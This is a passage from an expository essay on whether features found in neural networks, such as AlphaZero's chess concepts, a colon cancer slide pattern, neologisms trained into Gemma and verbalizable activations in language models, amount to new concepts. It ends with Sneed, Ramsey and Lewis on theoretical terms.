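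min ‖*v* − Σ *β*ᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ *γ*ᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

where each sum runs from *i* = 1 to *k*, and the minimum is over the weights *β*ᵢ or *γ*ᵢ. The first term is the error in rebuilding the concept from human-game directions, and the second is the error in rebuilding it from AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions do better.

The published formula takes these directions from the columns of *U*, which must be a notation mistake. With one row per position, each column of *U* has 17,184 entries, one for each position, while a concept at layer 19 has 16,384 entries, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The directions in activation space are the columns of *V*, or equivalently the columns of *U* if the matrix has one column per position.

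Suppose the space has three dimensions. The two strongest directions for human games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the two strongest for AlphaZero's games are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The concept is *v* = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

- With *k* = 1, the human direction can supply only the 0.6, leaving an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's can supply only the 0.8, leaving 0.6² = 0.36. The score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.
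- With *k* = 2, the human directions still leave 0.64, but AlphaZero's rebuild the concept exactly. The score is 0.64.

The concept (0.6, 0.8, 0) would instead score −0.36 and −0.64. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

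### What the novelty score measures

The "human" directions come from AlphaZero's network as it processes positions from human games, so the score measures how the network responds to human play, which may differ from what humans can conceive. A grandmaster may understand a long-term queen sacrifice but avoid it because one slip would lose the game. Schut and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may come from motivation, since AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while people also try to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. Different motivations would show up in the games even if AlphaZero and people had the same concepts.

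The score can also be positive for a concept that occurs in human games. In the three-dimensional example, suppose human games also excite (0, 0, 1), but so weakly that it is third on the human list. The scores for *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 stay the same, so the concept still looks new. Both errors fall to zero only at *k* = 3. The score may therefore reflect how prominent a concept is in each set of games, unless *k* is large enough to include the weaker directions.

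The comparison probably also favours AlphaZero because the concept vectors came from its games. A vector fitted to one set of games tends to be easier to rebuild from the directions those games activate. One could measure this bias by extracting vectors from human games in the same way and counting how many pass as "new". Without that figure, it's hard to interpret the finding that nearly three-quarters of the remaining concepts passed.

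The novelty filter has the advantage of requiring neither a description of the concept nor a list of known ones. It is best treated as a way to choose promising candidates for a human test.

### Teaching four grandmasters

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces this kind of test, which judges a machine's discovery by whether people can use it, to the AI researcher Donald Michie. In 1988, Michie distinguished three kinds of machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions, a strong one also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong one teaches it to people well enough for them to use it. Schut and colleagues tried to achieve ultra-strong learning without an explicit statement, by having the players learn from examples.

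The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess. Each studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player, which made 13 in total. The test had three phases:

1. The player tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles per concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated.
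3. The player tried new puzzles for the same concepts, usually four per concept.

Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a count that seems to include the repeated ones. Puzzles were assigned at random to the first and last phases. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. They had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts, and in each phase they summarised their thinking in their own words.

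| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6%, which would be right for 7 of 16.) Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

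Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, but the standard error does not fit the other figures. With eight rises, three zeros and two falls, all in whole puzzles and averaging 0.85, the standard error must be at least 0.3, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. A cruder check also gives some evidence of improvement, since at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. However, this check treats the 13 concepts as independent when they came from only four people.

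The players' improvement also doesn't show that they learned a particular concept. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of practice. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely for experts, who look for such moves all the time. That is reasonable, but even an expert may search differently after seeing a dozen strange solutions in a row. For the student network, they used random positions as a comparison. The equivalent for people would be a group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. No two players studied the same concept, so it is also impossible to tell whether a player improved because the concept was teachable or because the player learns quickly.

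The blog post raises a different doubt. Its author thinks players often know an idea and see it in a position but reject it because they miss a critical move later in the line. If so, the grandmasters might have failed the first test because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, not because they lacked the concept. This would not explain why they improved, since seeing a dozen or so solutions does not make anyone much better at calculating, but it does make their low first scores weaker evidence that the concepts were new to them.

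A more direct test would measure whether players understand the concept itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes teaching a person a superhuman chess concept through examples and quizzes, then measuring how well they can predict whether it applies to new positions. A player could find AlphaZero's move in every puzzle without noticing that four of them have anything in common, and that player would fail this test.

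### Familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations

Schut and colleagues say that the discovered concepts often combine and apply chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional human principles. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5, which invites Black to drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The resulting position differs only in that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, with no immediate gain, and is better with the pawn on h6 but would be losing if it were still on h7.

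The plan combines ideas that any grandmaster has. Provoking a weakness is standard and so is a sacrifice, though players rarely give up a queen for long-term advantage. Nothing here suggests that understanding the concept requires a theory. It involves no new law of chess, and the grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four after seeing only examples.

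The vector is harder to assess, because it is supposed to pick out something that many such plans share. Schut and colleagues describe this concept as exploiting tactical motifs and the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description is short and uses only known terms, but it would fit a great many good plans. They admit that it may not capture the concept's depth, and that it may not be obvious what their two examples have in common. The vector may represent a single idea that nobody had singled out, which would make it a describable new concept. But it may also mix several familiar ideas, and Schut and colleagues note that a plan can involve more than one.

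They tried to clarify the concept's meaning with a graph that links it to known chess concepts, and found connections with White's control of space and with recapturing pieces. These links suggest what the concept is related to, but unlike a regression on the known concepts, they don't measure how much of it those concepts explain.

On this evidence, it is safer to conclude that the concept is a composition of familiar ones. To show that it is more than that, researchers would have to show that no short description in ordinary chess terms works as well as the examples. They could give some players only the best available description and others only the puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, then test both groups on new positions. If the groups did equally well, the concept would be a composition. If only the second group improved, that would be stronger evidence that the examples conveyed something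 the familiar terms missed.

Later authors have mostly taken the more generous view. Hewitt and colleagues cite the study in their case for new words and describe its concepts as "alien, but learnable". *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) calls them machine-specific concepts that can be transferred to humans. Neither description reflects how little data the human test provided. Schut and colleagues are more careful. They call the test a proof of concept and ask for a larger study.

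No independent replication seems to have appeared. The closest follow-up, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), extends the idea of contrasting lines of play to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. It finds concepts with sparse autoencoders instead of solving a separate optimisation problem for each one, and its code is public.

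Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another program of grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper ones. This fits with Schut and colleagues' choice to search AlphaZero's late layers, although a layer where familiar concepts are hard to detect does not necessarily contain new ones.

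Outsiders can't repeat the extraction exactly because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. But they could repeat the human test, this time with a control group, because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used.

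## Describing and naming an unfamiliar feature

The four grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples alone, so their results do not show whether a good description would have taught them as much. Researchers can test a description separately by checking whether someone given only that description can predict what the feature will do.

### Scoring a description

Researchers already use this test when they name an autoencoder's features. A person or a language model sees only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on new inputs. The description's score is how well those predictions match the feature's actual activity. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), researchers first automated the procedure in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2, and others then applied it to sparse autoencoders.

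Suppose a unit is active on citations of court cases, and readers use a description of the unit to predict which of 100 new passages activate it. Half of the passages do. A reader given the description "legal language" marks 45 of the 50 active passages, but also 25 inactive ones from contracts and statutes, and so classifies 70 passages correctly. A reader given "citations of court cases" marks 48 active passages and 2 inactive ones, and classifies 96 correctly.

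Even a score of 96 out of 100 can be misleading, because the test set contains a much larger share of active passages than ordinary text does. If the unit is active on one passage in 1,000, a reader who wrongly marks 4% of inactive passages will mark about 40 of them for every active one, so the description covers much more than the feature. Including near misses, such as references to journal articles, makes the test stricter. A description can also score well by naming something that merely accompanies what the unit responds to. Šekrst and Geld point out that such a label may fail when the data change.

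One possible cause of a low score is a poor description, such as "legal language" for a feature that English has a better phrase for. Researchers can ask several people, including specialists, to write descriptions and revise them after seeing the errors. If the score rises, English already had better words for the feature. If it doesn't, someone else might still write a better description.

The feature may also be a mixture. Suppose a unit is active on French recipes and on tide tables. A phrase broad enough to cover both, such as "lists of quantities", also covers receipts and football results, so it will score badly. If researchers sort the active inputs into groups and describe each group, the score should rise, and they can conclude that the unit combines two familiar concepts.

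A feature may also follow a single pattern that readers have no words for. To check, researchers can give some people the best available description and others labelled examples, as in the comparison suggested for the chess players. If the people with examples predict new cases much better, the pattern is learnable and the description is incomplete. If neither group does well, people might need a theory to understand the feature, but it could equally be an artefact or too faint for people to see.

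### A pattern in colon cancer slides

Pathologists have adopted at least one pattern that a machine found. Wulczyn and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network on slides from 3,652 cases of stage II and III colorectal cancer to predict which patients would die of the disease. In tests on two further sets of cases, the network assigned a higher risk to a patient who died of the cancer within five years than to one who did not about 70% of the time.

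To find out what the network was using, the researchers tried to predict its risk scores from known quantities. Features that doctors already record, such as how deep the tumour has grown, whether it has reached the lymph nodes and how abnormal its cells look, explained only 18% of the variance. The researchers then used another model to group small patches of tissue by appearance, and these clusters explained 73–80% of the variance.

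The cluster with the highest risk showed groups of poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that no longer resemble the tissue they came from) next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named it the tumour adipose feature. The people they asked to identify it in patches of tissue were 87–95.5% accurate.

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested whether pathologists could use the feature without the network. Two pathologists examined slides from 258 patients by eye and found the feature in 120. After adjustment for tumour stage, patients with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). Where the feature was widespread, the ratio was 1.87. The pathologists agreed on whether it was widespread in 90% of cases, and would have agreed in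 about two-thirds by chance alone.

People had learned to apply a category that came from a machine, and it gave them information about new patients. But finding it may not have required a network. In the same year as the network study, other researchers described a pattern they had found by looking at slides, which they called SARIFA. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* defines it, for colorectal and stomach cancer, as at least five tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells, with no connective or inflammatory tissue in between. The minimum of five separates it from tumour budding, an established category for single tumour cells and clusters of up to four.

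SARIFA is a composition because pathologists already knew every term in its definition. The machine's feature is "very similar but not identical" to SARIFA, and its boundaries are less clear. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the two in detail and treats them as independent discoveries of the same kind of interaction between tumour and fat.

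Other networks have since identified similar tissue. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports that the cluster most strongly associated with spread to the lymph nodes consisted of inflammatory cells and fat, with occasional tumour cells. Brockmoeller and colleagues had recently used deep learning as well and reported "inflamed adipose tissue" as a predictor. The lymph node study cautions that a machine-learned cluster may contain several kinds of tissue pattern, so that no precise definition will fit every patch. The same could be true of the tumour adipose feature. Testing its description against sample images, as suggested above, would help show whether it is more than a composition.

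A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, also notes that several independent networks have linked contact between tumour and fat to worse outcomes, so the link is unlikely to be an artefact of one network. However, all its studies used existing records, so differences in treatment or in which slides were available may have affected the results.

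The description also does not explain why the feature predicts death, and pathologists could recognise the pattern before anyone had settled on an explanation. Wulczyn and colleagues suggested that the fat itself might matter, perhaps through obesity or bowel inflammation, or that the pattern might reflect an irregular, invasive tumour border. Later work has linked SARIFA to the way tumours use fats and to changes in the immune response.

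### What judges see in a face

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. An algorithm given only the pixels of defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions.

To test whether the algorithm's output reflected only familiar influences, Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for demographic characteristics, including race, and for facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as how attractive or trustworthy a face looks. The output still helped to predict the judges' decisions, so it reflected something that these controls did not capture.

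To help people name the feature, the researchers used a generative network to make pairs of realistic artificial faces, one with a higher predicted chance of being jailed than the other. Participants compared the faces and described the differences in their own words. They often said one person looked better groomed. The researchers then made new pairs that differed in predicted risk but not in grooming, and participants named another trait, a heavier or fuller face. Judges were less likely to jail defendants with either trait. Other people rated real mug shots for the two traits to test whether the names applied outside the artificial pairs.

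Ludwig and Mullainathan report that neither the public nor experts already knew, even tacitly, that these traits mattered. The discovery was new in the weakest sense distinguished earlier, because "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" were familiar ideas and only their connection with jailing was unknown. The procedure favours familiar ideas because participants have to say what they see. If part of the algorithm's signal came from an unnamed facial pattern, participants would probably have described the nearest thing they had a word for.

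### Teaching a language model a new word

Existing English was enough in both cases. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect that it often won't be, because machines that outperform people are likely to develop more concepts that people lack. They propose giving such concepts new names, which would let people refer to a concept before they fully understand it. A useful name would have to be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative. The people being taught would also have to be able to learn the concept, which is why the three researchers approve of teaching AlphaZero's ideas to top players.

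In a small demonstration, researchers trained a word for what Gemma, a language model from Google, considers a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained the word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not" good answers, the average was 3.2. In one case, Gemma refused a request for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, which matched its tendency to give refusals low scores. The researchers learned something about Gemma's standards this way, but they could have described it with existing words.

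*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method more thoroughly. A language model represents each token it reads by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one token, a new word, to a small version of Gemma and trained only its embedding. Each training example was a question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer". Training raised the probability of answers that showed the desired concept relative to the model's usual answers. Because the rest of the model stayed fixed, the new word could work only by drawing on abilities the model already had.

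They trained words for seven simple concepts, each on 2,100 examples, and tested them on 100 new questions. The score is the share of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples that the word closes:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

Gemma's answers usually averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged about 2 sentences, which closed 98% of the gap.

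The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant. Its descriptions were often informative, although it had been given no definitions. For the word it had learned for "wrong answer", it described answers that lacked complete, coherent or meaningful content. To test such descriptions, the researchers replaced each new word in the prompt with its description and measured the effect on Gemma's responses, a method they call plug-in evaluation. For the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and used a stronger model to condense the replies into a single instruction. They also tested one-word synonyms that Gemma generated.

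| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the longer descriptions worked almost as well as the words themselves. But a description can score high without meaning the same thing as the word. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, yet it called for random strings of characters, misspellings and unfinished sentences, which goes well beyond being incorrect. The experiment also provides little evidence about concepts people lack, since the researchers chose all seven concepts in advance and could describe them in a few words.

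### Machine-only synonyms

Some of Gemma's synonyms made little sense to people. In an early, informal experiment, it offered "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the same request reduced the median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms, because they have the intended effect on a model but people see little or no connection in meaning.

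It is unclear how strange this is. Each embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and many of the synonyms seem to reflect that word. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Asking for a "precise" answer might also shorten a reply for ordinary reasons. Comparing these synonyms with arbitrary words in the same prompt would show how much of the effect is specific to them. The result with Gemini is more striking, but the two models come from the same company and may have learned similar associations from similar data.

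A description's score can depend on whether a person or a language model reads it. For example, the machine-only synonym "lack" conveys brevity to two language models but hardly anything to a person. A researcher who wants to know whether people can acquire a concept therefore has to test people.

### What a model can put into words

Asking a model about a word it has learned assumes that the model can report what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to measure how much of a representation is available for such reports. Their method looks for directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

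*J* = E[∂*h*′ / ∂*h*]

where *h* is an activation at that layer and *h*′ is the final layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in *h* would affect *h*′, and E is an average over positions in 1,000 texts. Combining *J* with the matrix that the model uses to choose its output gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, rather than what it happens to say in one context.

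The researchers then recorded how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented various concepts when asked to talk about them. They approximated each representation with a sum of at most 16 word directions, each with a positive weight. This sum, the verbalizable part of the representation, typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

Although the verbalizable part was small, it had far more influence than the remainder on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of its choice, such as soccer, with that of another item, such as rugby. When they swapped only the verbalizable parts, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainders, adjusted to the same size. The word directions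 were bound to have some effect on words, because the researchers had defined them that way, but the remainder's small effect was less predictable.

The figure of about 6% doesn't measure how much of a concept language can capture. It depends on using only 16 directions, each for a single token, and many concepts need longer phrases. It also concerns what the model can report, which may differ from what people can describe. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test in which the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the verbalizable part. The model then said that the passage was in French, but continued it in fluent Spanish when asked. Whatever made the model write in Spanish was outside the verbalizable part, yet people can describe it with the word "Spanish".

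### Rebuilding activations from text

Another method allows whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model, the verbalizer *V*, to turn an activation into English, and another, the reconstructor *R*, to turn the English back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

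‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

The text therefore has the same role as the list of active units in a sparse autoencoder. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The descriptions might have been a private code between the two networks that only looked like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions also had some connection with the model's behaviour. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and related words to match) in a description of the model's plan for a rhyme, and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction, the model ended the line differently about half the time.

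Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a description is correct. The descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, although they were more reliable about its general theme. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can identify an activation without explaining what it does, much as an address identifies a house without describing it. For example, a verbalizer could copy out the text the model has read. Because that text determines the activation, the copy could allow a perfect reconstruction without interpreting anything.

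In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained these autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model. At first, the descriptions became better at revealing the historical period of a text and the techniques the model used to solve mathematics problems. With further training, they became worse at both, even though reconstruction continued to improve.

The descriptions revealed some information that the model hadn't reported. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a blogger's age, a book's period or an essayist's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But these are familiar categories, and researchers could check the answers only because they already knew them. The method would probably do worse with an unfamiliar concept. The verbalizer first learns to imitate summaries written by Claude, and a penalty keeps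 it close to that style, so it is likely to describe anything new in familiar terms or leave it out. The 60–80% figure shows that English text can carry much of the information in an activation to a trained decoder, but not how much a person could learn from that text. The unexplained part may be due to imperfect training as much as to a lack of suitable words.

### Does a long enough description always exist?

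Someone might object to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim that a new word is only a convenience, because existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. They largely concede this, since their argument from words like "house" was about convenience.

The results for "like" support the objector. The trained word closed 103% of the gap, while the model's description closed only 32%. The concept was using "like" a lot, which English can express in a few words. The description scored low because the process that produced it failed, but the scores alone could suggest that English had no way to express the concept. The same failure could easily occur with a feature that nobody has yet managed to describe.

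However, people can't always use an accurate description. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also trained a word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. That definition is short and exact, but nobody could tell whether an answer fits it without running Gemini. Examples did not help Gemma much either. With five in the prompt, 28% of its answers met the condition, compared with 67% when it used the trained word. Anyone can consult a list of every case seen so far, but the list doesn't help with the next case.

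The reply is therefore right that neither a new word nor the length it saves is evidence of a conceptual gap, but it is wrong if it means that people could always learn a concept from a description. To make a convincing case for a gap, people would have to learn to apply the feature from examples and then try to explain it to others. If the others could learn it from the examples but not from the best descriptions, the group's existing words would not capture something its members could learn. None of the studies above provides such a case, and the two patterns that people named, in tumours and in faces, were easy to describe.

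## Terms that get their meaning from a theory

People may fail to learn a feature from descriptions or examples because what it tracks makes sense only within a theory. Philosophers of science call words for such things theoretical terms and have worked out in some detail how a theory can give a word its meaning.

### Two accounts of a theoretical term

On one account, a theoretical term names something that people can't observe, such as an electron. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "observe" to mean perceiving directly, without instruments or inference. He admitted a continuum from plain seeing to elaborate measurement, so where to draw the line is partly a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some problems with this distinction. If instruments don't count, nobody observes anything through a pair of glasses. Newton also used colour words, which seem clearly observational,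 for particles of light far too small to see.

On the other account, a term is theoretical if the laws of a theory determine its meaning. Understanding "force" largely means knowing how to find the size of a force, which requires Newton's laws of motion or laws about particular forces, such as gravity.

This second account is more useful for judging features. Lewis (1970) points out in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that "living creature too small to see" refers to something unobservable in words everyone understands. A feature that tracked microbes would be easy to describe even to people who had never seen a microbe. In contrast, physicists can calculate entropy from ordinary readings, but they needed a new law to single it out.

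Lewis also doubts that any terms are theoretical in themselves, so he distinguishes terms by their history, separating those a theory introduced from those people already understood. The old terms can come from anywhere, including earlier theories, and people need not be able to analyse them. "Voltage" was once a new term in the theory of electricity, but it is an old term for someone proposing a theory of nerve signals.

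### Sneed's criterion

In 1971 the philosopher Joseph Sneed proposed a way to test whether a term depends on a theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, a term is theoretical for a theory *T* if every method of finding out, even in part, what the term applies to relies on some law of *T*. A method relies on a law if we would no longer have reason to trust the method when we suppose the law is false.

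Force is theoretical for classical mechanics because every method of measuring it uses some law of classical mechanics. Suppose a spring pulls a 2 kg trolley, which accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. Newton's second law gives the force on the trolley as 2 × 3 = 6 newtons. If the spring stretches 1 cm for every 2 newtons and has stretched 3 cm, Hooke's law also gives 6 newtons. Weighing something relies on the law of gravitation.

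Distance is not a theoretical term in classical mechanics, because a ruler would be just as trustworthy if Newton's second law turned out to be false. Mass is harder to classify. Physicists can work it out from collisions using a separate theory, but Sneed's followers still counted it as theoretical because that theory seemed to reduce to classical mechanics.

The criterion also reveals a difficulty that Sneed called the problem of theoretical terms. To test the second law on the trolley, we need to know the force. We can get it from the spring only if Hooke's law is true, and testing Hooke's law also requires values for forces. Both laws give 6 newtons, which is evidence that they are consistent with each other, but neither can be checked entirely on its own.

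Terms can also depend on a theory that is less exact than mechanics. Biologists call two DNA sequences homologous if they descend from a common ancestor sequence. They judge this partly by the generalisation that two sequences are more likely to be homologous if fewer mutations would turn one into the other. The generalisation is only statistical, but without it biologists would lose one of their main ways of applying the term.

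### Applying the criterion to an extracted feature

Sneed's criterion seems to imply that no feature is theoretical, because a network computes a feature by arithmetic and we can read off the result without assuming a law of nature. That is correct if "feature" means only the number the network produces, but it leaves open what the number measures.

A network trained on videos of trolleys and springs might have a unit whose activity is proportional to the force on the trolley. Researchers can call the unit a measure of force only if they have compared its activity with forces worked out in some other way, and all the other ways use laws. If those laws were in doubt, the claim that the unit measures force would be in doubt too. Similarly, anyone can read the scale on a gas thermometer, but treating the reading as a temperature relies on a law about how gases expand.

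The tumour adipose feature is different because pathologists can check the network's output by looking at the slide, without needing a law that explains why the pattern predicts death.

The criterion still applies as long as researchers ask what would justify the claim that a unit measures a property. The property is theoretical for a theory if every possible check relies on one of that theory's laws, and it isn't theoretical if researchers can check new cases by inspection.

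Sneed's criterion works less well when the theory is unknown, which is the case that matters most for novelty. Before anyone had the laws of mechanics, researchers would have seen the trolley unit only as something that helped to predict motion and matched none of their concepts. An artefact of the videos could have looked much the same. The criterion can confirm that a category needed a theory only after the theory is known.

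### A Ramsey sentence for two laws

If a theory gives a new term its meaning, it should be possible to say what the term means by stating the theory. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, provided the main tool for this in 1929. Take a toy theory about amber rods, in which the only new term is "charged":

1. Every rod that someone has rubbed with fur is charged.
2. Every charged rod attracts scraps of paper.

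In symbols, with ∀*x* for "for every rod *x*", the theory is

∀*x* (Rubbed(*x*) → Charged(*x*)) ∧ ∀*x* (Charged(*x*) → Attracts(*x*))

To form the Ramsey sentence, replace the new term with a variable *X* and say that something fits:

∃*X* [∀*x* (Rubbed(*x*) → *X*(*x*)) ∧ ∀*x* (*X*(*x*) → Attracts(*x*))]

Ramsey's method replaces the theory of charged rods with a single sentence, "There is some property that every rubbed rod has and that only rods that attract paper have." This sentence doesn't use the word "charged", but exactly the same conclusions follow from it in the old vocabulary, such as that every rubbed rod attracts paper. Craig's theorem also removes new terms, and though it generally replaces the theory with an infinite list of axioms, those axioms don't have to generalise about properties as Ramsey's sentence does.

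Suppose there are just four rods, someone has rubbed rods 1 and 2, and rods 1, 2 and 3 attract paper. If we treat a property as the set of rods that have it, then *X* must include rods 1 and 2 and leave out rod 4. Two sets fit, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. Lewis calls anything that fits this way a realization of the theory.

The two laws therefore don't settle whether rod 3 is charged. The new Ramsey sentence is true whether we add "rod 3 is charged" or "rod 3 is not charged" to the theory. Ramsey concluded that a statement containing a theoretical term has no complete meaning outside its theory. He compared such a statement to a sentence from a story that begins "Once upon a time".

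### Lewis's definition

Carnap used the Ramsey sentence to divide a theory into two parts. The Ramsey sentence makes the factual claim that something has the required properties. A second sentence gives the new term its meaning by stating that if anything fits the theory, the thing the term names fits it. In the rods example, this leaves open which of the two sets "charged" picks out.

Lewis wanted new terms to be fully defined, so he required that exactly one thing fit. Write *T*[*X*] for the two laws with *X* in place of the new term. The Ramsey sentence says that at least one *X* satisfies *T*[*X*]. The stronger claim that exactly one does is

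∃*X* ∀*Y* (*T*[*Y*] ↔ *Y* = *X*)

The definition then names whatever makes this true:

charge = the *X* such that, for every *Y*, *T*[*Y*] ↔ *Y* = *X*

Charge is the one property shared by all rubbed rods and found only in rods that attract paper. If nothing fits the theory, the term names nothing, as with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released. Lewis would let the term name whatever comes closest to fitting if the theory is only slightly wrong. If several things fit, the term also names nothing.

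Since two sets fit the laws about rods, "charge" does not yet name anything. A third law could help, such as one saying that any rod that has touched a charged rod is charged. If rod 3 has touched rod 1, and rod 4 has touched nothing, only {1, 2, 3} fits all three laws. But if rod 4 had also touched rod 1, it would have to be charged, and since it doesn't attract paper, no set would fit. Lewis notes that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none.

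The sets {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} also form the kind of pair that Padoa's method uses, so the first two laws don't imply an explicit definition of "charged". Beth's theorem provides one only if the old facts would settle the new term in every possible situation. Lewis requires only that exactly one thing fit the theory in the actual world, so his definition doesn't follow from the laws alone. He argues that scientists who introduce a term with a theory also implicitly assert the definition. He suggests checking this by considering what people would say if they learned that several things fitted a theory. It would support Lewis if they called the theory false, and Carnap if they still called it true.

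The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that George Bealer argued in 1978 that these are not definitions in the proper sense, and that Balcarras agrees with him in a 2026 paper but defends Lewis's approach with some qualifications. Quantities such as temperature also raise a practical difficulty, because scientists have measured the temperature of only some objects, and the evidence may fit many ways of assigning temperatures to the rest.

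### What people lack before they have the theory

If Lewis is broadly right, old words are enough to define a new term once the theory is known. People had the words "rub", "fur", "attract" and "paper" long before they had a theory of electricity, but they did not yet know that certain laws were true.

The difference between a describable new concept and a theory-requiring category is therefore whether people already have the theory that defines it. A theory-requiring category can become describable when someone discovers the relevant laws.

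This also explains why searching through ever longer descriptions is unlikely to be enough for a category that requires a theory. Someone could have written down the definition of charge by chance before anyone knew the laws, but they would have had no more reason to think it picked out a real property than to think countless other definitions did.

A definition of this kind usually won't make a feature a composition either, because it has to include every law the term depends on. For any serious theory, that makes the definition far too long to count as a short combination of known concepts.

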